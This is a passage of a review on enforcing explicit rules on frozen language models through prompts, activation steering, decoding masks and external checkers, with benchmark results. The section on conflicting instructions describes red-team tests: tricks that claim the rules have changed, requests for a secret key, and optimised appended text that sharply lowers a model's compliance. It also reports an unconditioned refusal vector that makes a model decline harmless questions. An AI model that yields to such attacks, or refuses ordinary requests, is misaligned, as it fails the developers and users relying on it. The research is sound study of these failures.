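# Steering large language models with explicit rules at inference time, without supervised training

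## What does it mean to steer a model with a rule at inference time?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text should come next. The estimates depend on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set during training. Inference is the later phase, when people use the trained model to generate text from an input and its weights stay fixed. A frozen model is one whose weights don't change while people steer it.

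Steering a frozen model with a rule means intervening during inference so that the output obeys an explicit statement of what it must or must not be, or of what should happen under a given condition. Researchers use "steering" in a narrow and a wide sense. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reserves the term for methods that alter a model's internal numbers, and notes that other work also applies it to instructions in the prompt. The wide sense suits the study of rules better, because a developer with a rule to enforce can usually choose among several places to intervene.

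### How a frozen model produces text

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. They operate on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The model replaces each token of the input text, the prompt, with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, 2024).

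*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's computation using a residual stream. Each token position has one running vector, and every component of every layer adds its result to that vector instead of overwriting it. The numbers in the stream at any moment are the model's activations. Because the components pass on information by addition, anyone with access to the stream can add a vector to it too.

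Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind of information a position has on offer, and the value is the information itself. The weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ (or to itself) is

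$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The head sums the values in proportion to these weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at position $i$. The weights always sum to one, so attention is a fixed budget, and a long document in the prompt competes for it with the one sentence that states the rule. The second part of the layer, the feed-forward block, then processes each position separately and adds its own result.

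After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the only candidates are a comma with logit 2, the word "and" with logit 1, and a full stop with logit 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, here the comma, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation until it picks a special token that ends the reply. A ban on commas therefore has to hold at every step, and a long answer has hundreds of steps.

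A model's weights change only during training. Pretraining adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer it. For example, it may follow a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that matters most here, uses pairs of instructions and good responses, and minimises the average of $-\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction})$. It is supervised training because every instruction comes with a response to imitate.

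### Kinds of rule

A surface constraint concerns the form of the output, such as its length, its letter case or the presence of a particular word. Many surface constraints are verifiable constraints, which a short program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 types of verifiable constraints.

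A conditional rule has the form "if the request is X, do Y." The system has to recognise X and then do Y, and it can fail at either step. It can also do Y when X is absent. For example, a model told to refuse requests for legal advice could refuse every request, which would never break the rule but would make the model useless.

Rules of inference, by contrast, produce new facts from known ones. In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write such a rule as $\sigma \vdash \varphi$, meaning that if $\sigma$ is true then $\varphi$ is true, whatever names replace the variables. Their example is "if person A likes person B, then person B likes person A", so if Mike likes Jane, then Jane likes Mike. To use the rule, a model must match the names in the question to the variables, check that the rule applies, and draw the conclusion. A mistake in this process leads to a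 wrong answer, even if the answer is well formatted.

Policies combine many rules that depend on one another. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested models on company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages (roughly 8,000 to 79,000 tokens). A procedure in section 12 may depend on an authority defined in section 4, use a template from section 18 and have a deadline set in section 9. In several tasks, the model should stop, notify the right person and not take the requested action.

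Another distinction applies to all of these. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) separates criteria that rest on knowledge, such as the weight of a suitcase, from criteria that rest on belief, such as whether a message is meant to harm. Someone has to judge the message's intent before a rule about harmful intent can be applied, and when a language model makes that judgement, the rule is only as reliable as the model.

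### A running example

Most of the methods are easier to compare on one small set of rules. Suppose a company runs a general question-answering assistant and wants it to do the following:

1. Answer in lowercase.
2. Use no commas.
3. End with "Hope this helps!"
4. Decline if asked for legal advice.

Even this short list needs some interpretation. Taken literally, rules 1 and 3 contradict each other because the closing phrase has a capital H. The phrase therefore has to be an exception to the lowercase rule. Rules 1 to 3 also apply to refusals, so a correct reply to a tenant who asks whether to sue the landlord would be "sorry but i can't give legal advice. Hope this helps!"

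A few lines of code can check rules 1 to 3. Rule 4 applies only under a condition that takes judgement to assess. Asking what the word "lease" means is probably not a request for legal advice, but asking what a clause in one's own lease means might be. The company could, for instance, define a request for legal advice as one that asks what a particular person should do about a legal problem. That would add a rule of inference to the list, and with enough definitions and exceptions the list would become a policy.

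### Where a rule can act

Lee and colleagues list five places to intervene in a language model: the weights, the prompt, the token embeddings (the vectors that initially represent the tokens), the activations and the decoding step. Changing the weights is training. The main ways to enforce rules on a frozen model are through the prompt, the attention weights, the activations, the output tokens, or a program outside the model.

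Prompt steering adds instructions or examples to the text the model processes. In the running example, the company would put the four rules in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes the user's message. Prompt steering requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works on models that a provider offers only over the internet.

Attention steering increases the weight that the model gives to the words of the rule, without changing the prompt's wording. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) describes how Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum even though its prompt told it to avoid investments. The model had given the instruction very little of its attention. Guaranteeing the instruction a modest minimum share of attention produced a compliant answer, while an extreme share produced incoherent text.

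Activation steering changes the residual stream. In its simplest form, it replaces the vector $h$ at some layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a steering vector (a direction associated with the desired behaviour) and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Researchers usually compute $v$ by comparing activations with and without that behaviour. A refusal vector alone would implement rule 4 poorly, because it acts on every request. When Lee and colleagues added one to a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model declined even to name two countries that use the euro. They therefore use a second vector to check whether the activations resemble those of a given class of request, and add the refusal vector only when they do.

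In constrained decoding, a program checks the possible output tokens before each choice and sets the logit of any that would break a formal rule to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. In the three-token case above, blocking the comma leaves "and" with 73% and the full stop with 27%. If an instruction in the prompt instead lowered the comma's logit from 2 to −2, the comma would still have a probability of 3.5%, and sampling over thirty such choices would produce at least one comma about two times in three. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that prompting and fine-tuning shift probabilities, whereas a mask removes options. The mask guarantees only the form of the finished text, not its meaning, so it can enforce rule 2 but cannot detect legal advice.

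Finally, a rule can be placed in a separate program. Nair and colleagues have a language model extract the facts from a query, such as the number and weight of a passenger's bags, and pass them to a logical solver that applies the airline's rules. This model never receives the full policy text. *PolicyGuard* (2026) keeps the policy in the prompt of a customer-service agent and adds a language-model checker that examines the conversation before any action that changes a customer's data. If a required step is missing, the checker blocks the action and returns a message about what to do next. In the running example, ordinary code could check rules 1 to 3 and request a new answer if a check fails, but rule 4 would need a model as the judge.

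### What "without supervised training" can mean

A method is label-free if it uses no human-provided correct answers for the target task. Label-free methods still vary widely in how much data and preparation they need, and can be ordered by those amounts.

Some methods need no data at all, such as writing a rule in the prompt or blocking commas. Hewitt and colleagues combined the output probabilities of a base model, Llama-2-7B, with three hand-written rules that gradually make ending the reply more likely, penalise repetition, and shift the probabilities of 15 words. The results won 24.4% of automatically judged comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of the same model, compared with 2.4% for the unmodified base model. The rules still relied on human knowledge, because the people who wrote them knew what good answers look like.

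The next level up uses unlabelled contrast pairs. The two inputs in a pair differ only in whether the rule or behaviour is present, and nobody has to write a correct reply to either. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) pairs a request for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi with the same request plus an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format.

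For a rule like number 4, the pairs must be varied, so researchers often use model-written data. Lee and colleagues used a model to generate 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, 4,050 in all, and matched each prompt with a harmless instruction from an existing dataset. No annotator had to sort the prompts by hand, but the category named in the request to the model still served as a label.

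Many methods also have settings, such as the layer or the steering strength, and choosing them often requires a labelled validation set. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, used 1,000 labelled examples from each of four tasks to find out which attention heads to steer. In one variant they left out the task they were about to test, so they needed no labels for that task but still needed them for the other three. Stolfo and colleagues need only contrast pairs to build their vectors, but they still tested different layers on held-out requests and scored the results. Scoring takes little effort for verifiable constraints, because a program can check the output, but for legal advice a person or another model has to decide what the right outcome was.

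Of these steering methods, trained add-ons involve the most training. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, train small models to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a module that moves activations step by step towards a described concept. Both methods keep the language model frozen, but they train new parameters, so the whole system is not training-free.

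"Without supervised training" usually means without further supervised training, because the frozen model has often had some already. All eight model families that Lee and colleagues steered had gone through supervised fine-tuning. Stolfo and colleagues worked mainly with instruction-tuned models, including Mistral 7B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. (Most direct comparisons of activation steering with prompting use open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger ones.) Zhang and colleagues, however, steered the pretrained models GPT-J and LLaMA-7B.

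It is not entirely clear how much the earlier tuning contributes. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives a higher probability to the right response for an instruction than to a good response for a different instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. Models seem to learn much of the link between instructions and answers from pretraining alone. Developers increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining, which could explain the result, but OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any, showed the same pattern (74.5% and 74.3%).

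### Why act at inference time

One reason to steer a model with rules at inference time is that the rules can change quickly. The review *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's training is hard to revise after release, while company policies change and legal requirements differ between jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the problem for content moderation. A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the policy behind the labels, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the written policy as an input along with the content to classify, so a developer can revise the policy by editing the text.

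The same arrangement makes the rule readable. A moderator or lawyer can inspect a written policy, and the developer can also read the reasoning that the model generates before its verdict. A set of weights can't be read this way. Steering vectors are only partly readable, because a person wrote the rule that produced the vector, but the vector itself is a list of several thousand numbers.

Efficiency is a more mixed motive. Steering at inference avoids collecting examples and training on them, which matters most to developers who have few examples, but it can add computation to every query. OpenAI reports that reasoning about safety policies has taken up to 16% of total computation in some of its launches, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. When Nair and colleagues put an airline's baggage policy in the prompt, each query averaged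 about 11,700 tokens, compared with about 1,200 when the rules were in the solver. Short rules add far fewer tokens, as with the four in the running example, which total fewer than twenty words.

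## How well do models follow rules written in the prompt?

Prompt steering needs only the text of the rules, so most developers try it first, and other methods are worth the effort only if they work better. It can work almost perfectly for a single simple rule. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on one constraint at a time. The model obeyed a ban on commas every time and an instruction to write in lowercase 97% of the time, but produced the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. Models follow rules less reliably when several apply at once, and even less so in long conversations or when users ask for something the developer has ruled out.

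### How programs check compliance

Zhou and colleagues built the 541 prompts of IFEval by adding one to three constraints, drawn at random from their 25 types, to ordinary requests. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The instruction-level score is the share of constraints that a model meets. The stricter prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which the reply meets every constraint.

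Both scores come in a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring runs each constraint's checking program on the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also runs the program on versions of the reply with the asterisks for bold or italic text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. A constraint counts as followed if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes.

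In the running example, loose scoring helps if the assistant opens its reply with "Sure, here it is:". The capital letter breaks rule 1 and the comma breaks rule 2, so the reply fails both under strict scoring. Loose scoring removes that line, and the reply passes both rules if the rest of it follows them. Loose scoring can also resolve the conflict between the lowercase rule and the required closing phrase. If "Hope this helps!" is on its own line, the lowercase program can ignore that line while the program for rule 3 still finds it. However, a reply that exceeds a word limit may also pass once its first line is removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

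In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of IFEval's prompts under strict scoring, and Google's PaLM 2 Small did so in 43.1%. The scores in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) are 94.0% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and 87.5% for MiniMax M2.5. Scores this high make it hard to tell good models apart, and there is reason to doubt that they measure a general skill. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) points out that even some models with 2 billion parameters score above 80%, and that developers commonly generate training data aimed at this kind of test. At least one developer built such data from IFEval's list of constraints.

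IFBench, a successor to IFEval, keeps the method but changes the constraints. It applies 58 new types of constraint to 300 real, previously unpublished user requests. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between scores on the two benchmarks to overfitting, but they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so the gap alone doesn't prove overfitting. Their training experiments are better evidence. Adding more of the IFEval constraint types to a model's training raised its IFEval score but had much less effect on its IFBench score.

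IFBench scores then rose quickly. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created the benchmark, reported 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. The leading Claude models scored only 54% to 59%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the top in general ability. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs benchmarks on new models, dropped IFBench from its overall index because the test no longer separated frontier models well enough, which is a little surprising given how far apart the May scores were. The top score has barely risen since, with Grok 4.3 leading Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard at 83.3% in November 2026.

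### Ways of stating a rule

A developer can put the same rules in the system prompt or in the user's message, and can write them as a list, a table or a paragraph. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested both choices. Five models were given 10 to 160 rules and wrote short essays. Every prompt included five rules that set a word range, a first word, a closing sentence and a number of paragraphs, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules required or forbade particular words.

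No format for the rules was best overall, and the differences were generally small. Markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings and bullet points, gave no model a reliable advantage over plain text, and Qwen 35B did up to 4.8 percentage points worse with it. Gemini Flash was the exception. With 40 rules, it followed 18 percentage points fewer of them when they were written as prose than when they were written as plain lines. In many of the failed cases, it returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

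The placement of the rules mattered at least as much, but its effect varied by model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. The same change lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer therefore has to test both placements on a given model to know which is better.

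Repeating the rules has better support. The literature review in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes two tests. In MMMT-IF, models answered questions about images over up to 20 turns while up to six requirements accumulated. Restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. In a 2026 study by Mittal, models had to obey formatting rules while working on a second, demanding task, and repeating the rules at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90–100%. In both tests, something else came between the rules and the answer, so repetition probably helps less in a short prompt with four rules at the top.

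Rule order seems to matter mainly in long lists. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) found in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* that models neglected later instructions more than earlier ones, and that this bias peaked at around 150 to 200 instructions. Vasileva (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* that with 12 rules or fewer, a rule's position had almost no relation to how likely models were to follow it.

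Few-shot prompting adds a few worked examples to the prompt, each with a request and a good reply. Examples can clarify what a rule's wording leaves open, such as whether "Hope this helps!" keeps its capital letter in an otherwise lowercase reply. It is unclear how much they add to a clearly stated rule, because the benchmarks in this section state their rules in words and supply no example replies. Few-shot prompting also isn't strictly label-free when the examples come from the target task, since someone has to provide a few correct answers.

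### Many rules at once

Simple arithmetic explains much of why models fail more often as rules are added. If a model obeys each rule with probability $p$, and failures are independent, it obeys all $k$ rules with probability $p^k$. A model that is 95% reliable on each rule obeys all of ten rules only 60% of the time. At 99% reliability, it obeys all of ten rules 90% of the time, but all of fifty rules only 61% of the time. A study that reports the share of rules obeyed can therefore show much higher compliance than one that reports the share of replies that obey every rule.

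IFScale, a benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, measures the share of rules a model follows when it writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given keywords. With 500 keywords, the best of the 20 models tested in 2025 included 68%. Accuracy fell in three patterns as keywords were added. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generate working notes before they answer, stayed nearly perfect up to 150 keywords or more, then declined. GPT-4.1 declined in roughly a straight line. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply at first and levelled off at 7–15%. When given many keywords, the models mostly left words out entirely and seldom used a wrong form, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

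Most of those limits have since risen. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* describes a rerun from about May 2026, in which new models scored 100% at 500 keywords. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find the new limits. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the keywords at up to 5,000, except for a dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half at 2,000. Some failures were also new. Beyond 5,000 keywords, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.

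Arize warns that its result covers only the inclusion of named items, so it doesn't show that a model can follow 5,000 rules in general. Including a keyword is unusually forgiving because nothing the model writes later can undo it, and keywords don't conflict with one another. By contrast, a model can break a ban on commas at any step, and a word count depends on the whole reply.

Vasileva's test uses a much more varied set. It has 36 types of verifiable constraint, from avoiding a letter to writing a sentence that correctly states its own length, and combines up to 12 of them in one request. The same GPT-5.5 that handled thousands of keywords fell below a 50% chance of satisfying every constraint at just seven. Claude Opus 4.7 did so at six, and 12 of the 15 models at three or fewer. Averaged over models, the share of individual constraints satisfied fits the formula

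$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each additional constraint lowers the success rate on all of them by about 8%. With eight constraints, models satisfied 41% individually, but met all eight in only 5.7% of cases.

Some of the weaker results may be due as much to formatting as to the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, put its answer inside the requested tags only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the checkers scored the full response, including any working it contained.

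Vasileva also found very few pairs of constraints that interfere with each other. The average correlation between failures was only 0.067, so rearranging or regrouping the rules is unlikely to help much. Models met all eight constraints 5.7% of the time, far more often than the $0.41^8$ (less than 0.1%) expected if failures were independent. This is probably because the 0.41 average pools strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones, so it describes no particular model. The kind of rule does matter. Structural constraints, such as an exact paragraph count, deteriorated about twice as fast as lexical ones, and constraints that only require a single yes-or-no decision hardly deteriorated at all.

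Eliav's rules, most of which concern single words, fall between these extremes. The table gives the percentage of replies that obeyed every rule, averaged over formats and placements.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
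| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 23.8% of its replies when given 40 rules. If failures were independent, that would mean it followed each rule about 96.5% of the time. So a model can follow each rule reliably and still break at least one in most of its replies.

Kutomanov tried to measure the limit using rules that are all equally simple. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program can determine the right answer at every position. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about half as many when the text was packed as densely as possible with words to replace. Kutomanov hopes to use such measurements to estimate the load of ordinary prompts but has not yet done so.

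Extra computation at inference time helps only a little. In Vasileva's experiments, asking the model to plan its answer first did not change the threshold, while self-correction or taking the best of five attempts raised it by one or two constraints. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested several ways of revising a finished answer, on older open models. The largest gain was 7 points with two instructions and 4 points with ten. Before any revision, the compliance of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 88% with two instructions to 66% with ten.

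### Long conversations and long policies

A system prompt has to govern a whole conversation, but models follow its rules less reliably as the conversation goes on. Kutomanov's review reports this decline on two benchmarks. In Multi-IF, which adds one constraint at the second turn and another at the third, compliance by OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over three turns. In SEQUOR, where conversations run to 50 turns, accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. Replacing a constraint mid-conversation restored accuracy to its original level for a while, but it then fell faster.

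In Mittal's study, the second task most reduced compliance with requirements about the end of the answer, by up to 50%, and hardly affected compliance with prohibitions. The assistant in the running example would therefore be more likely to forget "Hope this helps!" than to use a comma.

Losing track of a rule in a long text doesn't seem to be models' main problem at moderate lengths. Eliav asked five models to look up facts about invented places and creatures in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, and they answered 98–100% of the questions correctly. Most of the company handbooks that Panavas and colleagues used are probably within that range. But Eliav's questions included the name of the thing to look up, while people rarely mention the clause that governs their request to an office assistant. The NoLiMa benchmark, which Kutomanov also reviews, removed the words shared by the question and the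 relevant passage, and GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as email or a file system, must also notice that there is something to look up.

Surge AI's HANDBOOK.md tests whether agents follow company policies. Surge AI gives the examples of a dismissal that needs written authorisation from one of two specific people, and an expense over $5,000 that needs a manager's approval in a particular channel. Each of the 65 tasks takes place in a simulated company with email, calendars and files. The agent has to find the handbook, work out which rules apply and follow them until the task is finished. Notes by Lex summarises the result in the title *LLM Agents Do Not Reliably Follow Company Policies*.

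Other benchmarks have found similar results. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on long instructions from real agent applications, and performance generally declined as the instructions grew longer or contained more constraints. According to Kutomanov, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting the work into smaller tasks with shorter instructions. Vasileva cites CCTU, a 2026 test of tool use under many constraints, in which no model completed more than 20% of the tasks without violating a constraint.

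Results on AdvancedIF, also from Kutomanov's review, are more encouraging. GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of the dialogues, some of which test system prompts. But a language model graded these dialogues, and such grading can produce scores that are too high. When Harada and colleagues gave models ten verifiable constraints at once, a judge model passed 65.7% of the answers, while a program passed only 21.3%. For policies that no program can check, there may be no strict score to use in correcting the judge model's score.

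### When instructions conflict

In the tests described so far, nobody tries to make the model break the rules. In practice, a user may ask the company's assistant to ignore rule 4 and say whether to sue the landlord. Developers generally assume an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes precedence over the user's instructions.

*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test, the RULES benchmark, which has 14 scenarios with 19 rules that each forbid or require a behaviour. In one scenario, the model must never reveal a secret key. The user's messages range from unrelated chat to direct requests for a violation and simple tricks, such as announcing that the rules have changed, and a few lines of code check each reply. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly, but most of the more than 100 models tested failed a significant share of the cases. Putting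 the rules in a system message made little difference. GPT models gained at most 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, while Claude and the Llama-2 chat models lost up to 0.3. Deliberate attacks lowered scores far more. When Mu and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to find text to append to the request, Vicuna 7B's pass rate on prohibitions fell from 69.6% to 17.0%.

Developers have since trained models to prioritise the system prompt, with uneven results. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. They put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. All eight open models in the study followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that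 followed the system prompt ranged across models from 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

A model might follow the system prompt only because it comes first, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first one. Moving that instruction to the system prompt raised the rate by 45 points in Gemma-4-31B and by 20 in gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 15 to 29 points in both Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B.

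Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tested whether Llama-3.1-8B's activations predict which of the conflicting instructions it will follow. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, and it predicted the winning instruction with 97% accuracy. A classifier that received only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions reached 80%, because certain conflicts nearly always go the same way. The 17-point difference indicates that the activations contain information about the outcome that those surface features don't. It doesn't show that the model represents the system prompt as having authority.

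The signal can also be used to change the outcome. In a test with four of the conflicts, adding a steering vector to the activations raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The vector was the average of four classifiers' directions, one for each conflict. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes gave only 15.6% compliance. All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the four conflicts concern format and wording, not safety.

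Any method that relies on automatic checks can overstate compliance, because a program that only looks for a feature of the text can find it in gibberish. In one failed setting in these experiments, the checker reported 27.6% compliance, about twice the rate without steering, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. In the running example, the word "the" repeated two hundred times would pass both the lowercase rule and the comma ban. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore labelled every reply as genuine or broken and calculated compliance over the genuine ones only. This stops gibberish from counting as compliance, but a setting that ruins most replies could still score well on the few genuine ones, so the share of broken replies has to appear next to the compliance rate.

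### Base models without instruction tuning

Even without instruction tuning, base models follow simple rules surprisingly well. Mu and colleagues gave base models a plain conversational template with no examples. The base version of Llama-2 7B scored higher on RULES than any other model of its size, and the official chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma did significantly worse than their base models. For most base models, no other model was better at both obeying prohibitions and meeting requirements on the adversarial cases. Fine-tuning did help some larger models, such as Qwen1.5 72B.

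Another experiment suggests that a base model can often produce a compliant reply even when its first reply breaks the rules. Mu and colleagues had base Llama-2 7B generate 32 replies to each message and used the benchmark's checker to select the best. This raised the score by about 3.3 points out of ten but took 32 times the computation. The gain would be smaller in a real application, which would lack a perfect checker for many of its rules.

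Mu and colleagues note that their result resembles an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, whose URIAL method puts a few example questions and answers before the user's request. This approach, called in-context alignment, is meant to get from the prompt what developers usually get from fine-tuning. Obeying rules is only part of that. RULES limits replies to 100 tokens and checks only whether the rules were followed, so a model can score well on it without being much use as an assistant. When Hewitt and colleagues compared whole answers, the unmodified base version of the same Llama-2 7B almost never beat its instruction-tuned counterpart.

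## Can models reason correctly with rules they are given?

A model can obey "use no commas" without working anything out, because the rule applies the same way to every reply. But to reason with rules of inference, a model must choose the right rule, match it to the facts and draw the conclusion. Sun and colleagues call this inferential rule-following.

Suppose the company in the running example spells out its ban on legal advice in three rules:

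- A. If a message asks what a particular person should do about a legal problem, it requests legal advice.
- B. If a message asks what a legal term means, it requests a definition.
- C. If a message requests legal advice, the assistant declines.

A tenant writes that the landlord has kept the deposit and asks whether to sue. In rule A, "a particular person" matches the tenant and "a legal problem" matches the dispute, so the rule implies that the message requests legal advice. This meets the condition of rule C, so the assistant declines. Rule B is irrelevant, even though "deposit" is a term that a lease might define. A model could go wrong by choosing rule B and explaining what a deposit is, or by applying rule A and then answering anyway.

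### Rules stated in plain English

Logic programs have made such deductions for decades, but only after someone wrote the rules in a formal language. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) tested whether a transformer could work from English sentences. Its RuleTaker datasets describe small invented worlds with up to 16 facts and 9 rules. In one, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true and takes two steps to prove. After training on problems of up to three steps, RoBERTa, an early and fairly small transformer, judged 97.6% of five-step statements correctly. After training on at most two steps, it judged only 37.2% correctly, worse than guessing.

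Clark and colleagues left open whether this counts as reasoning. Their result also depended on tens of thousands of labelled examples of exactly this task, while a frozen model must apply rules that first appear in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues tested that case with RuleBench, which they built from six existing datasets on subjects such as family relationships, harmful content, theorems and court judgments. Each question has one "golden rule" that applies to it. Seven models, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4o, answered the questions with no rule, with the golden rule alone, and with the golden rule mixed with 2 or 30 irrelevant ones.

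The golden rule usually helped a great deal, especially on family relationships and court judgments, which require more complex reasoning. Adding irrelevant rules reduced the gain. GPT-4o answered 81.2% of the family questions correctly with the golden rule alone, but 65.5% when two irrelevant rules were added. Rewriting the rules as logical formulas mostly lowered accuracy. With three rules in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 62.7% on the same questions with rules in English and 43.1% with formulas.

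Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, did not help in most cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the written reasoning goes directly from question to answer, while choosing a rule requires trying several and rejecting most of them. They taught the technique with two worked examples in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning models, which learn it in training.

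Sun and colleagues also tested counterfactual rules. They replaced each rule's conclusion with a random wrong one and counted that conclusion as the right answer. A changed rule might, for example, make a mother's brother her child's cousin. GPT-4o's score with the golden rule alone fell from 81.2% to 37.5% on family relationships and from 99.7% to 8.2% on harmful content. GPT-3.5, generally a weaker model, did not get worse on either, so a more capable model isn't always better at following an unusual rule. Part of a rule's benefit therefore came from prompting models to use what they had already learned in training. This matters for company policies, which often depart from common practice.

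Sun and colleagues divided the failures into triggering errors, where the model chose the wrong rule, and execution errors, where it chose the right rule but drew the wrong conclusion. Triggering errors were more likely when the rule's condition was complicated, such as a chain of family ties, and execution errors when the condition was simple but the conclusion was strange. The analysis used only counterfactual rules, so it probably overstates how often models fail to execute ordinary rules.

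### Rules from airlines, sport and tax

A RuleBench question needs one rule, but real decisions often need many. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) contains 816 problems at three levels of difficulty, based on 95 rules from American Airlines' baggage policy, the NBA's regulations on player transactions and US tax forms. Each prompt included the rules for its domain, which took up to 20,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers when the prompt included no worked example.

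| Domain and model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
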